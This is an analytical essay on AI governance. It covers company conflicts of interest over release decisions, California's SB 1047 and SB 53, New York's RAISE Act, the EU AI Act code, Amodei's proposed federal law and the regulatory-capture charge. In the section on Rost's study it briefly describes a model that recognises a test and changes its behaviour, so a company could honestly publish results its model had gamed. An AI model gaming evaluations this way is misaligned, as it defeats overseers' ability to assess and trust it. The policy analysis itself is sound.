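The three accounts of expert advice all assume that the adviser and the decision-maker are different people. Technocrats trust experts because experts are supposed to care only about the right answer. In the decisionist account, a minister can overrule her advisers because she answers to voters for the result. The pragmatic account relies on people with different interests correcting one another. An AI company employs the experts, makes the decision and earns the revenue, so it satisfies none of these assumptions. This is true even if its safety staff are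 entirely honest and its leaders listen to them carefully.

The cut-off formula shows why honesty isn't enough. Suppose that holding back a safe model would cost $1 billion, all of it to the company, and that releasing a dangerous one would do $99 billion of harm, of which the company would bear $4 billion in damages and lost business. The public's cut-off is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The company's is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the company's experts correctly estimate a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, releasing it is the better choice for the company but a very bad one for everybody else. Better tests wouldn't resolve this conflict, because it doesn't come from a mistake about the facts.

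The companies were more cautious than this example suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays that no law appears to have required. One explanation is that their leaders care about more than revenue. Amodei offers another, compatible explanation. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts recruits and sometimes customers, and its rivals then copy the practice. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. If he is right, caution benefits a company only when outsiders can see it, so adding a visible safeguard would earn the company more credit than declining to relax a definition that few people have read.

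Britain's Ministry of Agriculture had a similar conflict of interest over BSE, but it answered to Parliament, which could eventually give the job to someone else. Existing AI laws cover only some of the companies' decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, applies to models OpenAI has released and only in some cases to those it uses internally. Pausing or restarting a training run seems to fall largely outside it.

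Anthropic and OpenAI both say they would welcome stricter law, and give reasons for not waiting for it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree that takes a whole day to say hello. He also thinks that careful developers at the frontier can make AI safer than it would be without them, and that a general pause would let authoritarian states develop powerful AI first. OpenAI is asking Congress for mandatory national rules, and intends to build common standards with other developers in the meantime, "with or without government support".

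The argument from speed is convincing when something has gone wrong. OpenAI had to stop a training run at once in September, and no legislature could have met in time. The argument is much weaker when a company wants to resume training or release a model. Those decisions expose people outside the company to new danger, which stopping does not, and they took longer. OpenAI spent 11 days on the restart in September, and more than three weeks passed between its first warning about Astra and its judgement that the safeguards were sufficient. A regulator with staff already inside the company could have reviewed either decision in that time.

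## Whether governments follow expert advice

In 2024 California came close to giving public authorities a say in whether companies could release AI models. SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The company would have judged the risk first, but the state's attorney general could have sued, and a court could have found the company's judgement unreasonable.

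The experts disagreed about the bill, so politicians could not follow the technocratic account and simply do what the experts advised. Bengio and Hinton supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued against it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

### From veto to law

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether people were using a model in a risky setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but said that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

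Despite that technocratic-sounding phrase, Newsom was weighing other aims too. He pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about holding back innovation. His first objection alone would support a bill that covered more models rather than a veto.

He then asked Li and two other academics, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to advise the state. Li and Bommasani, who became one of the lead writers, had both signed the article in favor of requiring a high standard of evidence before passing major AI laws. A politician who picks the advisers can influence the advice without having to reject it. In this case, however, the draft also went to reviewers with other views, including Bengio.

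*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on any bill. It covers only frontier models, because Bommasani and colleagues understood that to be Newsom's request, and so leaves out jobs and the environmental effects of data centres. Its approach, which it calls "trust but verify", is that companies should publish more about their systems, the state should protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harmful incidents, and outsiders should be able to check companies' claims. It also counts modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, so legislators would not have to wait for harm to occur before acting.

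Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The order of events gives some idea of what the experts' advice contributed. The bill included whistleblower protections from the start, before the experts had published a draft. Wiener added the main transparency rules in July 2025, a few weeks after they published the final version. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, describe their tests when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

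Legislators took less of the advice on verification. They dropped a clause from SB 53 that would have required annual outside audits from 2030. A company must say how much it used outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any. The law also has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

The law leaves each company to decide what chance of catastrophe is acceptable. Suppose a company published a framework in which it accepted a 1 in 100 chance each year that its model would kill 50 people. The attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million if the company lied about the risk or broke its own rules, but no state official could require it to set a lower limit. Voters and legislators could read the figure and object, but the law doesn't require the company to give one.

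The history of California's AI law partly fits the pragmatic account. The governor vetoed SB 1047, asked experts a different question, and signed a law with a more modest goal. But AI companies had lobbied against SB 1047, and if legislators had listened to them, we would also expect a law that mostly requires companies to disclose what they already do.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated a version much closer to California's, without that ban. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

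Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk, a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The definition gives numbers for the severity of harm but describes its likelihood only as "foreseeable and material," a phrase companies will be the first to interpret. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the public has no right to see the reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

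New York has also created an office to oversee the law, and the office could in time give officials enough knowledge to question a company's judgement. It made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Governor Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch".

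The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. They included Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the papers on risk thresholds and safety cases discussed earlier, so researchers could put their ideas into the code themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

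The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Each company writes and explains its own criteria for acceptable risk, and may go ahead only if it judges that its model meets them. But the Commission can overrule that judgement. From August 2026, the Act gives it the power to test a model itself, demand further safeguards, and restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it.

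The American laws could still change. Illinois has passed one that takes effect in 2027. President Trump signed an order in 2025 to curtail state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress could override the states. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks but bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

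### Amodei's outline for a law

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Companies could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. An agency would hold back models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

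The government could also block a release, or even a training run, that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". An agency with this power could stop releases that are worthwhile for a company only because other people would bear most of the harm. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, calls the combination close to a licence to train.

Amodei gives no number for unacceptable risk, but he wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland replies that contested calls seem unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. He still supports the power because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh their own risks. A good procedure could make officials give reasons and let others challenge them, but two honest officials could still disagree about how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm.

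The waiting period raises a similar problem, because the agency could lengthen it "substantially". The AI Futures Project estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by a median of three and a half to five months. A much longer wait might delay it by years. Choosing one would be a decision about how fast society changes as well as how safe a model is, so Congress would have reason to cap the wait or require its own approval for long extensions.

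| Question | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses which harms count? | Legislators | Legislators in general terms, then the experts who drafted the code | Congress, if it adopts his principles |
| Who establishes the facts? | Companies | Companies, though the Commission can run its own tests | Companies, public or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the companies |
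| Who sets acceptable risk? | Companies, apart from the severity of a catastrophe | Companies at first, then the Commission if it objects | Apparently a government agency |
| May officials reject a company's judgement? | Only if the company misleads them or breaks its own rules | Yes | Yes |
| Can political judgement reopen the question? | Yes, and a California department must suggest new definitions each year | Yes, and the Commission can change which models the rules cover | Yes, and states could pass stricter laws |

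Amodei's outline is decisionist in form, more clearly than Anthropic's own policy, because public officials would have the final say. It could become technocratic in practice if Congress let an agency's specialists define "unacceptable" and never reviewed their definition.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He describes the requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and says they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

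Fixed costs favour large companies. If assessments, audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $10 million couldn't afford them. But a law can exempt the start-up, as California and New York do by applying their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For those developers, $20 million would be less than 4% of revenue.

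Sacks has a better case against a threshold based on computing power alone. In October he criticised a bill that he said Anthropic had written, because it treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they covered only true frontier companies. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year. If the price halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $6 million in eight years. Legislators could meet this objection by adding a revenue test or reviewing the threshold regularly.

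Narrowing the law reduces the burden on small companies but makes it rely more on the assumption that danger comes only from large ones. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter, and Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. Amodei wants both. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that obeying an AI law should not protect companies from being sued for harm they cause through carelessness. One advantage of liability is that officials don't have to predict which models are dangerous. But the threat of being sued is a weak deterrent when the damage could far exceed what a company can pay. Courts can also act before any harm occurs.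 LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that a group of advocacy organisations sued five AI companies in November 2026 to halt further development. If they won, a judge would decide how much risk is acceptable.

Amodei's terms would keep liability, let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, and leave states free to pass stricter laws. These are odd terms for a company looking for protection, but they would be easier for Anthropic to meet than for some of its rivals, because it already has evaluators inside the company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic is ahead in the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help it stay ahead.

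The column *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) makes a subtler version of the charge of regulatory capture, arguing that industry has no need to capture rules it originated. The best reply is to change who writes the rules. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argues that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. Legislators could treat Amodei's essay as evidence from an interested witness, ask people with no stake in the companies to draft the law, and keep whichever clauses hold up. The charge is a good reason to do this, but it doesn't show that any particular clause is wrong.

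### Washington and Beijing

The White House has only partly heeded the warnings. In mid-September 2026, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 29 September, AI companies at the White House signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, and Amodei says it called for steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

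Trump made these remarks to different audiences, so they may not reflect a change of mind. They show him weighing the danger against other aims, chiefly staying ahead of China and avoiding regulation. Something other than the experts' warnings may also have moved him. AI was an issue in that autumn's elections, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that voters had sent a message that they were unhappy about it.

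Congress had not passed a new law eleven weeks after Amodei first called for one in September. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers and White House officials increasingly saw AI leaders as a political liability, which may be one reason. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and some of their leaders want to legislate, but Trump could veto their bills.

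China's leaders have also spoken of both danger and progress. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. In the same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The agency also promotes the AI industry, so it has two aims that may conflict, as Britain's Ministry of Agriculture had over BSE. China may adopt stricter rules than the United States, but this would not mean its experts were in charge.

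### Six arrangements compared

Even a government that acts on good advice has to justify its decisions to the people they affect. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements: software that predicts reoffending for American courts, the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices that use AI, the EU AI Act, nuclear inspection as a model for AI, Britain's AI Security Institute, and AI companies' voluntary commitments. Rost rates each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six criteria. One criterion, legitimacy, requires public reasons that the people affected could reasonably accept.

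Rost finds that legitimacy is strained more consistently than some other criteria, such as the ability to correct or shut down a system, though not in every case. The FDA gets an "adequate" for legitimacy and a "strong" for accountability, because companies must supply evidence that qualified outsiders can review, advisory committees meet in public, and the agency can recall a device.

The court software does worse, although its use looks decisionist because the judge makes the decision after considering the software's advice. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a program called COMPAS as long as they received written warnings about its limits and did not let it determine the sentence. But the company kept its method secret, so neither the judge nor the defendant could check the advice. Judges had the formal right to reject it, but that right was of little use because they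 couldn't tell when to exercise it.

The ratings are Rost's own judgements, on criteria Rost also devised, and one of the six cases is an analogy from nuclear weapons control. Legitimacy may suffer because AI systems have become harder to understand or because the institutions overseeing the most capable ones are new and weak. Rost's study doesn't separate these explanations, so Rost offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The FDA's record at least shows that experts can exercise a good deal of authority without losing legitimacy when a legislature has given them the job and outsiders can inspect their reasons.

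Rost also argues that disclosure works well against secrecy, as with COMPAS, but much less well when a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour. The California and New York laws rely mainly on disclosure. A company could comply with both by publishing an honest account of a test that its model had gamed.

### Expecting compliance and needing it

Critics who accuse AI safety researchers of assuming that politicians will obey them may mean that the researchers expect politicians to follow expert advice, or that their proposals work only if politicians follow it. Researchers can make the second mistake even if they don't expect politicians to listen.

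The proposals show little sign of assuming that governments follow expert advice. Karnofsky expected laws to follow once companies had shown that their commitments were practical, but he also expected political battles over them. Laws in California and New York partly match his prediction, since they adopt the form of the companies' safety frameworks but don't set a stricter standard. Amodei is campaigning for a law because he doesn't expect Congress to pass one unprompted.

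The proposals differ much more in how far they need politicians to act:

| Proposal | What politicians have to do |
|---|---|
| International scientific reports | Nothing, though the reports change little if nobody uses them |
| Companies' own thresholds | Nothing, but company leaders must keep their promises |
| Disclosure laws | Pass the law once and then enforce it |
| Amodei's power to block training | Pass the law, then stand by an agency each time it stops a powerful company |
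| The treaty of Scholefield and colleagues | Get the United States and China to join, then pause whenever the safety institutes say so |

Each further step gives a proposal another chance to fail. Amodei's law might need Congress to pass it, an agency to set a strict limit and a president to support the agency. If each had an independent 70% chance of happening, all three would happen only about a third of the time. But they aren't independent, because a president who dislikes regulation could veto the law and also appoint a lenient agency head.

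California's experience also suggests that politicians may adopt only part of a package of proposals. Incident reports are useful even without outside audits, but a capability threshold is much less useful if nobody outside the company can check the test. Researchers who propose a package should therefore say which parts depend on each other.

Researchers can also design proposals that require political courage less often. To block a training run under Amodei's outline, an official would have to decide that a particular model was too dangerous and defend that decision against its developer. The waiting period would apply to every much more capable model without anyone having to prove that the model was dangerous, and politicians would have to act to shorten it. Congress would still have to pass the waiting period into law.
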